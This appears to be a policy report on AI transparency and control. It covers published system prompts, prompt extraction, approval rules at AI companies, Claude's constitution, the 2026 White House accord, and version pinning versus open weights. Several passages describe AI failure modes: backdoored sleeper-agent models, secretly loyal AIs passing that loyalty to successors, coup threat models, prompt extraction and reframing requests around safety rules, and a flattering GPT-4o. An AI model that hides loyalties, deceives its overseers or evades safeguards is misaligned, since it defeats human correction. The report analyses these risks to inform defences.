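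A prompt is also a rough guide to a model's past faults. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compares prompts to warning signs, which hint that somebody once did something stupid. When Anthropic dropped a rule against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" from the Opus 4.7 prompt in April 2026, Willison guessed that the new model no longer needed it. The rule returned three months later in the prompt for Opus 5.

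Anthropic's June prompt for Fable 5 told Claude not to encourage people to rely on it or keep talking to it. The Fable 5.1 prompt dropped these instructions, which is a more important deletion but harder to interpret. Anthropic may have trained the new model to avoid this behavior, moved the instructions to unpublished text, or decided they were too strict. Outsiders know to ask about the change only because they can compare the new prompt with the old one.

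### What the published text leaves out

The clearest failure of xAI's published record is that it left out the "tell it like it is" instruction, one of those the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. xAI may have stopped using the instruction before it began publishing prompts in May, but the public copy was incomplete while the instruction was back in use. The software had added the instruction automatically, while xAI, as Willison pointed out, was updating its repository by hand.

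The repository also didn't cover the whole product. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had accidentally exposed the prompts for several personas. xAI had told one of them to convince users of conspiracy theories such as "a secret global cabal". None of these personas appears in the institute's list of the repository's contents.

The largest omission from Anthropic's published prompts is the tool instructions, which tell the model what each tool does and when to use it. In April 2026 Willison asked Claude to list its tools, and it listed 23, including web search, weather, maps and a search of the user's past conversations. These instructions can affect answers as much as the core prompt does. The line that steered Grok away from sources critical of Musk and Trump in February 2025 was in the part of its prompt about search results.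 If an Anthropic employee added a similar line to Claude's search instructions, it would not appear in the published prompts.

The unpublished prompt for chats with web search matters for the voting example, because Claude needs a search to give an up-to-date list of candidates. That prompt probably has the same voting rules, but outsiders can't read it. Anthropic also doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code, its programming tool, or Cowork, its office assistant.

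Both companies publish templates, which are prompts with gaps for software to fill. The Opus 5 prompt has a harmless placeholder for the current date and time. xAI wrote its prompts in Jinja, a template language that also lets the software include or skip whole passages. A template therefore shows what the model might receive, but the text in a given chat also depends on the user's settings and the company's other software. For example, the published Opus 5 prompt doesn't include the wording of the reminders that Anthropic may insert during a conversation.

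Developers who use the API can't rely on the app's prompt either. When Willison asked Claude Opus 4 through the API which model it was, it answered only that it was Claude, made by Anthropic. The app's prompt would have supplied the version. xAI discloses more here, because its repository includes the text it adds to API requests. OpenAI apparently added hidden text to GPT-5's API in August 2025. Willison asked the model for the date without supplying it and got the right answer. With an instruction to speak French, the model replied in French but still gave the correct date, so a developer's own prompt evidently didn't replace OpenAI's.

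### Checking that the published prompt is the one in use

Readers of either record have to trust that the company is using what it published. The simplest improvement would be to publish automatically. After the July 2025 posts, Willison urged xAI to make its repository update itself whenever the company deployed a new prompt. To catch a problem like the one on July 7, the system would have to copy the complete text just before it reached the model, including anything added by other software. It could also post a daily confirmation that nothing had changed, so readers could tell a stable prompt from an abandoned repository. Neither company appears to publish this way.

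A signed record would make it harder for a company to misstate later which prompt it had used. When the company put a prompt into use, it could calculate a hash, a short code that depends on every character of the text, then sign the hash and post it in a public log. The hash doesn't reveal the prompt, so the company could still keep the text secret for a while. If it later published a different text, that text's hash wouldn't match the one in the log. The signature would show only which text the company had vouched for. Proving that the model had received that text would require evidence from the servers, checked by someone independent. Neither xAI nor Anthropic appears to offer signed records of the prompts in use.

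xAI's GitHub history does have some protection against rewriting. Git, the software that stores it, gives each change an identifier calculated from its contents and everything before it, so anyone with an older copy could detect a rewritten past. The dates are less reliable, because the person making a change can set them. Willison did so openly when building a GitHub history of Anthropic's prompts, backdating each entry to match the date on Anthropic's pages.

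Willison's copy is useful because Anthropic doesn't control it. Software checks Anthropic's pages once a day, and another company's model, GPT-5.6 Luna, summarizes any changes, because Willison didn't trust Claude to summarize its own instructions without being influenced by them. If Anthropic now altered an old entry, the copy should show it. It is less certain what happened before these checks began. The institute counted three entries for Haiku 4.5 by June 2026, but in September Willison described that page as having an original prompt and one update. One of them may have miscounted, but Anthropic's page alone can't rule out that an entry has disappeared.

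Outsiders can also compare a published prompt with an extracted one, obtained by persuading the model to recite its instructions. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* describes a large public collection of extracted prompts whose Fable 5 entry includes memory and tool instructions missing from the version Anthropic published. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) uses the same collection. A regulator who receives a prompt under the EU's code of practice could make a similar comparison.

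An extracted prompt does not prove what a model's instructions are, however, since the model may paraphrase them, invent them or recite text from somewhere else. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy refused to reveal its prompt, although it sometimes began to recite parts of one. Willison later added that a display fault might explain this, or that Heavy might have been searching the web and finding the regular Grok 4 prompt. Publishing a prompt can therefore make extraction less reliable, because a model with web search may find the public copy.

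A model can also recite text it learned in training, so an accurate recitation doesn't prove that the text was in the prompt. The institute notes that Anthropic confirmed the authenticity of a long document extracted from Claude Opus 4.5. The company had used the document in training, so the model could recite it from its weights.

Willison found a neater check by accident. In Fable 5.1's prompt, Anthropic gives an example in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognizes the video game character Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a "comet-tailed skateboarding axolotl" instead. When Willison typed in the parent's request, Claude offered exactly that. A model is very unlikely to choose this animal by chance, so Claude had almost certainly received the published example. Such an odd detail can confirm that a passage is in use, but it can't rule out unpublished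 additions.

### Abusers and competitors

Published prompts describe some of a model's boundaries, and one objection to publishing them is that people can use those descriptions to get around the rules. Anthropic makes a similar argument in a prompt published in *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of its record for that model. It instructs Claude, when refusing something for child-safety reasons, to explain the principle but not which details gave the request away, because "narrating the boundary teaches how to reframe around it".

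Secrecy offers only limited protection, because the people most determined to evade a rule are also the most likely to look up an extracted prompt. It may still slow down casual abusers. A company could withhold the few passages that would help them and mark each omission. It could also keep the details of its filters private. This argument for secrecy applies only to safety rules. xAI protected nobody from abuse by not disclosing an instruction to ignore sources critical of its owner, and publishing Anthropic's voting rules would not make them more dangerous.

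Companies also worry that publishing prompts will help competitors. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* notes that people often think of prompts as a chatbot's "secret sauce". But Anthropic has kept publishing for more than two years, so it presumably considers the risk acceptable, and rivals can read extracted prompts anyway. The argument for secrecy is stronger for tool instructions, which Willison considers arguably more important than the published text for anyone who wants to get the most out of Claude. That may be why Anthropic leaves them out, but they are in the public collection too, where competitors can easily find them.

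Scrutiny may be a greater deterrent. Willison linked the lyrics ban to a lawsuit as soon as the prompt appeared, and a company's lawyers are unlikely to welcome that kind of attention. A company that expects it can move an awkward instruction into unpublished text or train the behavior into the weights, and its public prompt will then contain less to criticize.

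## Approval rules inside AI companies

A published prompt helps outsiders notice a change after the company has made it, but an approval rule can stop a bad change before it reaches anyone. Banks and cloud computing companies have used such rules for decades, and accidents have happened where the rules were missing.

In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading. A technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a disused function, which started running again when the market opened. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that no second technician had checked the installation.

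### How other software limits what one person can change

The simplest control is to separate permissions, so that the person who writes a change can't also deploy it. In a stricter version, the deployment software blocks any change that lacks a recorded approval from someone other than its author, and cancels the approval if anyone edits the change afterward.

A tamper-evident log records who changed what, and when. It links its entries with hashes, much as Git does, so nobody can rewrite an old entry unnoticed. The log is most useful if a copy is kept where the company's own administrators can't reach it.

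Companies also limit the damage from changes that get through. In a staged release, a change goes to a small share of users first, and staff compare those users' results with everyone else's. With automatic rollback, software restores the previous version as soon as a measurement, such as the error rate, passes a set limit.

Many companies apply these controls strictly to program code and loosely to configuration, the files of settings that the code reads. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Customers could hold back new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but not these files. A system prompt is configuration in this sense, though it is written in ordinary language.

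### One edit, step by step

At 3:15 AM on May 14, 2025, someone edited Grok's prompt to make it bring up South African politics. If xAI had used all of these controls, separate permissions would have stopped the edit unless its author was allowed to deploy prompts, and xAI has never disclosed whether that was the case. A second approver would very probably have stopped it either way, because the author would have had to find a colleague willing to approve the edit in the middle of the night.

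An approval rule works only if software enforces it and leaves no easy way around it. xAI, for example, said that someone had circumvented its review process. Companies also need an emergency route, because a harmful prompt may need fixing outside working hours. Using that route can alert several people at once, and a second person on call can read a one-line edit in a minute.

A log would have recorded who made the edit and when xAI removed it, two facts the company left out of its statement, but it would not have prevented the edit.

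The February 2025 edit that told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump is a harder case for approval rules because, by one account, reviewers looked at the update and missed the line. Requiring a second approver helps little if that person only skims the change. A simple automatic check might have done more by holding any edit that named a politician or the company's owner until a designated person had read it.

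Staged release would have worked well against the May instruction and badly against the February line. In a hypothetical example, Grok has a million conversations a day, and a new prompt reaches 1 percent of them, or 10,000, on its first day. If the May instruction derailed one answer in five, staff would have 2,000 bizarre answers to find. If the February line mattered in only one conversation in 20,000, there would be a 61 percent chance that the trial included no affected conversations, and any it did include would look normal.

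Automatic rollback has the same limit because it responds only to what the company measures. A check for off-topic replies could have ended the May episode in minutes. But if OpenAI had tied rollback to user ratings in April 2025, the flattering version of GPT-4o would have stayed, since users liked it.

Requiring a second person to approve prompt edits would not have caught the failure of July 7, 2025, because it was a change to other code that reactivated discarded instructions, much as Knight's old function was reactivated. Approval has to cover everything that reaches the model, not just the prompt file.

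Approval is an even weaker safeguard for changes to training. A reviewer can see that someone has raised the weight of user ratings from 0 to 40 percent, but can't tell from the number how the finished model will behave, so the reviewer's judgment depends on how good the tests are.

### What the companies have disclosed

Outsiders know little about who holds these permissions. Public documents from the four companies leave most of the following table empty.

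| Company | Who may change prompts | Who may change training signals | Who may change the model specification | Who can overrule a safety objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Employees, after a review; reviewers not named | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public |
| OpenAI | Nothing public | Nothing public on who decides | The text is public, the approver is not | Company leadership |
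| Anthropic | Nothing public | Nothing public | Lead authors named, approver not | The chief executive and one officer, under a 2024 policy |
| Google | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public | Unclear |

Outsiders know more about how companies handle safety objections, because companies publish frameworks for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews these risks, but leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. OpenAI said in 2024 that a committee of its board could also delay a launch. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It found that xAI has no procedure for making deployment decisions when its risk thresholds are breached.

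Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer had the final decision on whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Anthropic has since issued a third version, which the institute criticizes for retreating from an earlier commitment to pause.

These frameworks would not necessarily cover a change in a chatbot's politics or manners. In April 2025, the people who had doubts about GPT-4o were testing its tone, and they had no veto. OpenAI later promised that a model's bad behavior could block a launch, which gave such objections more weight, but the company did not say who would make the final decision.

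### Rule-breaking employees and rule-making leaders

Approval rules work only if the approver is free to refuse. Colleagues usually are, because an engineer who wants to slip a line into a prompt has no power over the reviewer, who risks nothing by saying no.

A chief executive or controlling owner, however, can order the edit, choose who reviews it or grant an exception. If the reviewers still refuse, the leader can change the rule so that the edit no longer breaks it. The two-person rule for American nuclear weapons has the same limit. It keeps an officer from launching a missile alone, but it doesn't require anyone else to approve a valid order from the president.

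Company leaders have already loosened rules that bound them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. Leaders can also press ahead without changing any rule. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives called for faster testing and that staff concerns about security went unheeded. Months later, there was a breach at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and OpenAI now faces a class action over it.

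Review offers some protection even against a company's leader. It forces the leader to involve other people, who may object, resign or talk to reporters, and a log gives them evidence. But Musk's case suggests that the threat of exposure does little to deter a leader who has already announced the plan. In mid-2025 Musk complained about Grok's answers in front of millions of people, and xAI changed the prompt soon afterward.

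### The argument about secret loyalty

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers the most extreme form of this problem. Anyone attempting a coup has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and coups have failed because such people refused. If AI systems could do their work, a coup leader would need far fewer people. Whether the coup could be stopped would then depend on whom the AI systems obeyed, rather than on whether thousands of people cooperated.

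People would probably notice and resist an AI that was openly loyal to one person. The paper therefore focuses especially on secret loyalty, in which a few people train a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. Such a model would behave normally in tests and daily use, so governments and armies might adopt it in good faith. Because AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones, a secretly loyal model might also pass the loyalty on to its successors without further intervention by the people responsible. Senior figures at an AI company are best placed to arrange this, though an employee or a foreign intelligence service might also try.

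*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) supports one step of the argument by showing that a hidden, conditional behavior can survive standard safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024, and safety training did not remove the behavior. However, a trigger tied to a date is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person. No case of deliberate secret loyalty in a widely used assistant has become public. The closest was Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions, which was apparently unintended and so poorly hidden that users found it within two days.

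Secretly changing a model is harder when more people would have to know. A training run at a large company now involves many people, which makes a conspiracy difficult. This protection is expected to shrink as AI systems take over more of the work of building AI.

They propose that companies write rules forbidding their models and customers from helping anyone seize power illegitimately, and test whether the models obey. They also want outside auditors to check models and training data for hidden loyalties, and security strict enough that nobody, however senior, can alter training alone. Companies would also tell outsiders what their models can do, and several independent bodies would have access to the most powerful capabilities. Most of these proposals extend two-person approval from the prompt to all of training. They also want governments to require these measures, since company leaders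 would be restricting themselves.

### Asking the model to refuse

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training and calls the "final authority" on its vision for the model (*Claude's Constitution*, 2026). One clause requires Claude to refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways. The clause applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself," as quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review.

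Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and an employee who refuses to break antitrust law. Wrongdoers need the cooperation of people like these, and the clause is meant to restore that check, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear losing. Claude is supposed to judge whether someone's pursuit of power is legitimate by considering whether they use a fair process, remain accountable and act openly.

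The clause could matter when a leader needs Claude to do something, such as write propaganda or plant a hidden loyalty in a successor model's training data. It would do much less against the kinds of changes described so far. Training adjusts a model's weights whether or not the model agrees. A model can read a new system prompt, but a line such as February's looks like a routine instruction about search results, and a model that sees one conversation at a time has little evidence of a grab for power.

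The obvious objection is that Anthropic wrote the clause and can rewrite it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that the company doesn't say who is in charge of changes or who must approve them. The US Constitution gets its strength partly from being hard to amend, but Mowshowitz accepts that it is far too early to make Claude's equally rigid, because the document is at best a second draft and will need correcting. That is a good reason to keep it easy to amend, but Anthropic could still state the procedure for doing so.

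Anthropic also tells Claude to give higher priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, including Anthropic's decisions to retrain it or shut it down. Claude may decline to take part in something and may openly disagree with being retrained, but it isn't supposed to use deception or sabotage to prevent retraining, even if it considers the people in charge illegitimate. There is good reason for this, since a model that fought retraining whenever it disagreed would be dangerous if its values were wrong. But it also means Anthropic can retrain or shut down a model that objects.

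Others doubt that the document binds the company at all. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes it as a tool for shaping the model, not a binding statement of Anthropic's beliefs or a source of legal liability. An essay in Lawfare likewise places the real power with the company that builds, configures and sells access to the model.

The clause is still something of an obstacle. Anthropic has published it, so deleting it would attract attention. And if training has built the refusal into Claude's weights, someone would have to retrain the model to remove it reliably, because editing the prompt wouldn't be enough. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company also keeps versions for safety testing that were trained without the usual refusals. A leader with access to one of those might not need to change the clause or retrain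 a model.

### The White House deadlines

If neither colleagues nor the model can reliably stop a leader, the check would have to come from people outside the chain of command. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord that includes some outside checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on the most advanced models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

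The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced dates agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

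Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a company could hire a firm that helped design the controls it is checking, or agree on an audit scope so narrow that a favorable report means little. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave room for both practices.

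The commitments only partly cover changes in a model's behavior. The accord covers monitoring of capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, and alignment could include flattery or political bias. But the dangers it names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to alignment "around critical areas" and cites unexpected access to digital systems as the concern. No published commitment mentions system prompts, reward signals or a second approver, or requires a company to tell users about a change.

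An auditor could still ask to see the log of prompt edits, and a company could include such edits in its January standards. The board committee is the only layer with formal authority over a chief executive, so it could in principle deal with a leader who acts within the company's rules. Its independence depends on who elects the board, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

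## Dated snapshots, version pinning and open weights

Approval rules and outside audits protect users only if the company carries them out. Businesses that build software on an AI model can also protect themselves by choosing which version they use. Through an API, they can request a version that the company has promised not to change. If the weights are public, they can download a copy and run it themselves, so they don't have to rely on the company's promise.

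### How aliases and snapshots work

Developers name a model in every request they send through an API. Some names are aliases, which the company can point to a new version at any time. Others are dated snapshots, which stay with one version. Choosing a snapshot instead of an alias is called version pinning.

At OpenAI, "gpt-5.1" is an alias and "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13" is a snapshot. OpenAI has usually offered the versions tuned for ChatGPT only under aliases such as "gpt-5.1-chat-latest", so a developer who wants the same model that ChatGPT users get can't pin it.

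Google pointed its alias "gemini-flash-latest" to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19. Software using that alias got a different model without any change to its code.

Anthropic used to put dates in its model names. "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" was a snapshot, and "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias that pointed to it. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company typically moved aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release. Anthropic dropped the dates with the 4.6 generation. Its *Model IDs and versioning* describes undated names such as "claude-opus-5-5" as fixed snapshots too, and calls the opposite belief a common misconception. If Anthropic updates the model, the new version gets a new name.

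A developer can't tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. In May 2026, Google Cloud listed "gemini-2.5-pro" both as a stable version and as the auto-updated alias that pointed to that version.

### What the companies promise

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed name | gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | claude-opus-5-5 | gemini-3.8-flash |
| A name that can move | gpt-5.1 | None since the 4.6 generation | gemini-flash-latest |
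| What stays fixed | The model version | Weights and configuration | Stable models "usually don't change" |
| Stated minimum notice of retirement | Six months; three for specialized versions; previews can get about two weeks | 60 days | Two weeks for previews |
| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Fail, or go to another model |

Anthropic makes the firmest promise about what stays the same. OpenAI offers the longest notice, but reserves the right to shorten it for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down on January 14. It gave three months' notice instead of the six its policy describes, and did not give a reason. Developers may sometimes be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity.

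Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a tentative retirement date for most current models, no earlier than a year after release. In June 2025, the company announced Claude Opus 3's retirement 189 days ahead, but its five retirement announcements in 2026 each came 60 to 62 days ahead. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service follow Amazon's retirement schedule instead.

Google's record is the least predictable. In *Model deprecations and replacements*, a thread on its developer forum, a developer worried about losing Gemini 2.0 Flash soon after launching an app. A reply said that stable models follow "a strict 12-month lifecycle". Google kept that model for more than a year and announced its shutdown 103 days ahead. But Gemini 3.7 Flash, released as a stable model on August 13, 2026, lasted 56 days. On October 8, Google began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and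 requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. Google announced both switches in its changelog the day they took effect, though it may have emailed customers earlier.

On November 16, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed 3.5 and 3.7 Flash as available to business customers. The same name apparently led to different models on different Google services.

Google's statements about the older Gemini 2.5 models didn't hold for long either. On September 18, it limited them to existing users but said they were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, shows that Google deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash 45 days later. Since December 1, Google has sent requests for 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash. It plans to do the same on December 15 with Gemini 4 Argon, which it released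 in October.

Redirecting requests keeps customers' software running, which is probably why Google does it. But it also changes the model, which customers pinned a version to prevent. With OpenAI and Anthropic, the software stops working instead, and somebody notices. A slightly different model is usually better than none for a shop's chatbot, but software that handles medical records should probably stop rather than switch models.

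A company can also break its promise by accident. Earlier in 2026, requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 models failed months before the October retirement date Google had listed. Developers in *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* reported that their applications were completely offline. In *Gemini 2.5 flash suddenly return 404*, someone who appears to work for Google blamed a configuration problem and said the rollback would take about 45 minutes to reach every region.

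None of these policies gives chat app users a fixed version. They choose a model by name from a menu, and the company can change the version behind that name, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. 9to5Google (2025) reported that Google's app gave no sign of the change when the company updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. App users can also get much less notice than developers. OpenAI gave most app users 15 days' notice before it retired GPT-4o, even though people had protested when it first removed the model.

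### A clinic's software through an update and a retirement

Suppose a clinic launches software in late May 2026 that uses Gemini to summarize doctors' dictated notes, including each patient's allergies and medicines. The software could request "gemini-flash-latest" or "gemini-3.5-flash", and for now it would get the same model with either name.

Before the launch, the clinic needs a test set. It might take 300 old notes, remove the patients' names, and have a doctor mark the facts that a correct summary must contain. The clinic's software checks each summary for those facts, and a doctor reads a sample for anything invented. The clinic should run each note several times, because a model's answers vary. A model that fails on 1 note in 100 would still pass all 300 about 5 percent of the time, so doctors should keep checking the summaries even after a perfect result.

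The clinic should save the test answers and keep the tests on its own computers. OpenAI used to host such tests for customers, but in June 2026 it announced that it would shut the service down on November 30 and told customers to move to another tool.

On July 21 Google releases Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google's policy is to move the "latest" alias to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. If the clinic uses the alias, it has those two weeks to request the new model by its own name, run the 300 notes and compare the summaries with the saved ones. If the email goes to somebody who has left the clinic, the summaries change without warning. If the clinic has pinned 3.5 Flash, its summaries still come from the old model, and it can make the same comparison when staff have time.

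The clinic also has to test whether its requests still work. When Google released 3.6 Flash, it deprecated several settings, including temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Anthropic's newest models reject requests that set a temperature other than the default. Software that used a low temperature to keep its summaries consistent would need a new method.

On October 8, Google redirects requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. The clinic that pinned 3.5 Flash then gets the update it had put off, whether or not it is ready. It will be fine if it tested 3.6 Flash during the summer. Pinning gave it 11 weeks to do that, but did not let it keep the old model permanently. If the API reports which model produced each answer, the clinic's software can also check the name and alert staff when it changes.

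A clinic that had pinned Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have faced a different problem, the model's retirement. Anthropic announced it on September 30, and requests began to fail on November 30. In those two months, the clinic should have run its tests on the replacement, let a few doctors try it, and kept the old version for everyone else until those doctors had reviewed the differences. It should also have requested a model name that doesn't exist, to check that its software would raise an alarm instead of filing a blank summary. After November 30, the saved answers would have been the only record of how the old model performed.

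Many clinics would buy such software from a vendor, which may choose the model version for them. Retell AI, which provides AI agents for phone calls, told a customer in *Why gemini 2.5 flash is removed?* that it had moved its agents from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash on May 2. It expected 2.5 Flash to be shut down on June 17, but Google kept it running until December. Retell warned that customers might have to adjust their prompts because the two models follow instructions differently. The cloud company Vercel also sent requests for Gemini 3 Pro to version 3.1, according to a reply in *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?* A clinic's contract should therefore name the model version and require the vendor to announce any change.

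### What a pinned version does not fix

Pinning prevents a change like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, in which new weights arrived under a familiar name. It leaves several other parts of the service under the company's control:

- The company can add text to a developer's request. OpenAI apparently did this when it gave GPT-5 the current date in August 2025.
- It can change its filters, so that the same model refuses more or fewer requests. Anthropic lists its safety classifiers among the things that can change under a fixed name.
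- It can change the routing, as Google did in October.
- It can change the serving software, which runs the model and picks each word from the probabilities the model calculates. In August and September 2025, faults in this software made some of Claude's answers worse, although the weights were the same.
- It can change the API itself. Anthropic's API version of October 21, 2026 rejects temperature settings for every model, old ones included, so a developer needs to pin the API version too.
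- It decides when the model retires.

Anthropic says such infrastructure updates have minor effects, and tells developers that these updates are the most likely cause if a stable model starts behaving differently. This helps when looking for a fault, but developers outside the company still can't see which component changed, or when.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

A company can retire a model without deleting its weights. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promised to keep the weights of every model the company has publicly released, and of models with significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at the time that this went further than anything other AI labs had done, but that users still needed some way to access the old models.

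Anthropic did not promise users continued access to the models it preserves. Storing weights is cheap, but serving a model means keeping machines ready for it, and the company says the cost grows roughly in line with the number of models it serves. It hopes to make past models available again at some point. Until then, only Anthropic can run them, so preserving Sonnet 4.5 does not help a user who relied on it. Researchers may benefit eventually, since they could use a preserved model to settle a dispute about how it used to behave.

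Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but made an exception and kept it available to paying users of the Claude app and to developers who apply. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company chose this model partly because many users and researchers loved it, and that it isn't committing to do the same for every model. So a company can keep a retired model available if it wants to, but users of other models have no claim to continued access.

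By October 2026, OpenAI had not answered the campaigners who wanted a similar promise about GPT-4o.

### Open weights

With open weights, users don't have to rely on a company's promise. Once people have downloaded the weights, the maker can't alter, retire or take back their copies. It can delete the weights from its own site, but copies elsewhere still work.

Anyone can check that a copy is the original by calculating its hash, the same kind of short code that could make a log of system prompts tamper-evident. If it matches the hash the maker published, the files are identical. A clinic's software could repeat the check each time it starts, and stop if the hash has changed.

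Even with a matching hash, the model may give different answers, because its output also depends on the prompt, the settings and the software that runs it. But the clinic now controls all of these, and if it leaves them alone, an outside company can't change them overnight.

People who use an open model through a website or app have less protection, because the host controls the prompt and the filters and could also replace the model. However, several companies can host the same weights, so a customer who dislikes one host's filters can use the same model through another. GPT-4o's users had no such alternative when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

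### Censorship in the weights

The maker of an open model still decides how it behaves when people first download it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. In DeepSeek's own app, a filter could remove an answer on a subject the Chinese government censors after the answer had started to appear. When the magazine WIRED ran the model elsewhere, it found that the filter was absent but the model could still be evasive or repeat the government's position. Training had put that part of the censorship into the weights, so every downloaded copy had it.

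Open weights also let outsiders try to remove R1's censorship. In February 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 with further post-training. Perplexity had experts identify about 300 censored topics, then collected about 40,000 prompts in several languages and trained the model to answer them factually. It reported that the new version answered sensitive questions and was about as good as the original at mathematics and reasoning.

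Can Rager and colleagues tested a smaller model from the same project in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), using a program that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss. In its normal form the model was robust, but some refusals in line with the Chinese government's position came back when they tested a quantized version. Quantization stores each weight less precisely to save memory, and people who run large models themselves often rely on it. The extra training had apparently suppressed the censorship without fully removing it.

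Perplexity could try this only because DeepSeek had published the weights, whereas no customer could have retrained GPT-4o in April 2025 to flatter people less. But finding a bias introduced in training takes work, and if nobody suspects it, it can stay in every copy of the model. Makers of open models usually disclose little that would help people find it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the description of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

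### The price in capability and money

Open models are less capable than the best closed ones, and the size of the gap depends on the measure. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, it estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

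Open models may also look better on well-known tests than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put them four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data.

A three-month gap hardly matters to the clinic, which wanted a version that would stay the same. A model that is good enough to summarize notes today will be just as good next year. The gap matters more to a programmer or scientist whose work depends on the strongest model available.

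Cost is a bigger obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, also called parameters, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, all of which has to fit in the memory of specialized chips. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes, which leaves some room for the data the model handles as it runs. Renting that server at an assumed $5 per chip per hour would cost about $350,000 a year, not including staff to maintain it.

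Moonshot's own API charges $2 per million tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and $10 per million that it writes, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). If the clinic sent 500 notes a day, each requiring the model to read 3,000 tokens and write 2,000, it would pay $13 a day, or about $4,700 a year. If the clinic ran the model itself, it would pay more than 70 times as much, because the server would be idle most of the time. A large hospital group could spread the cost of the server over far more notes.

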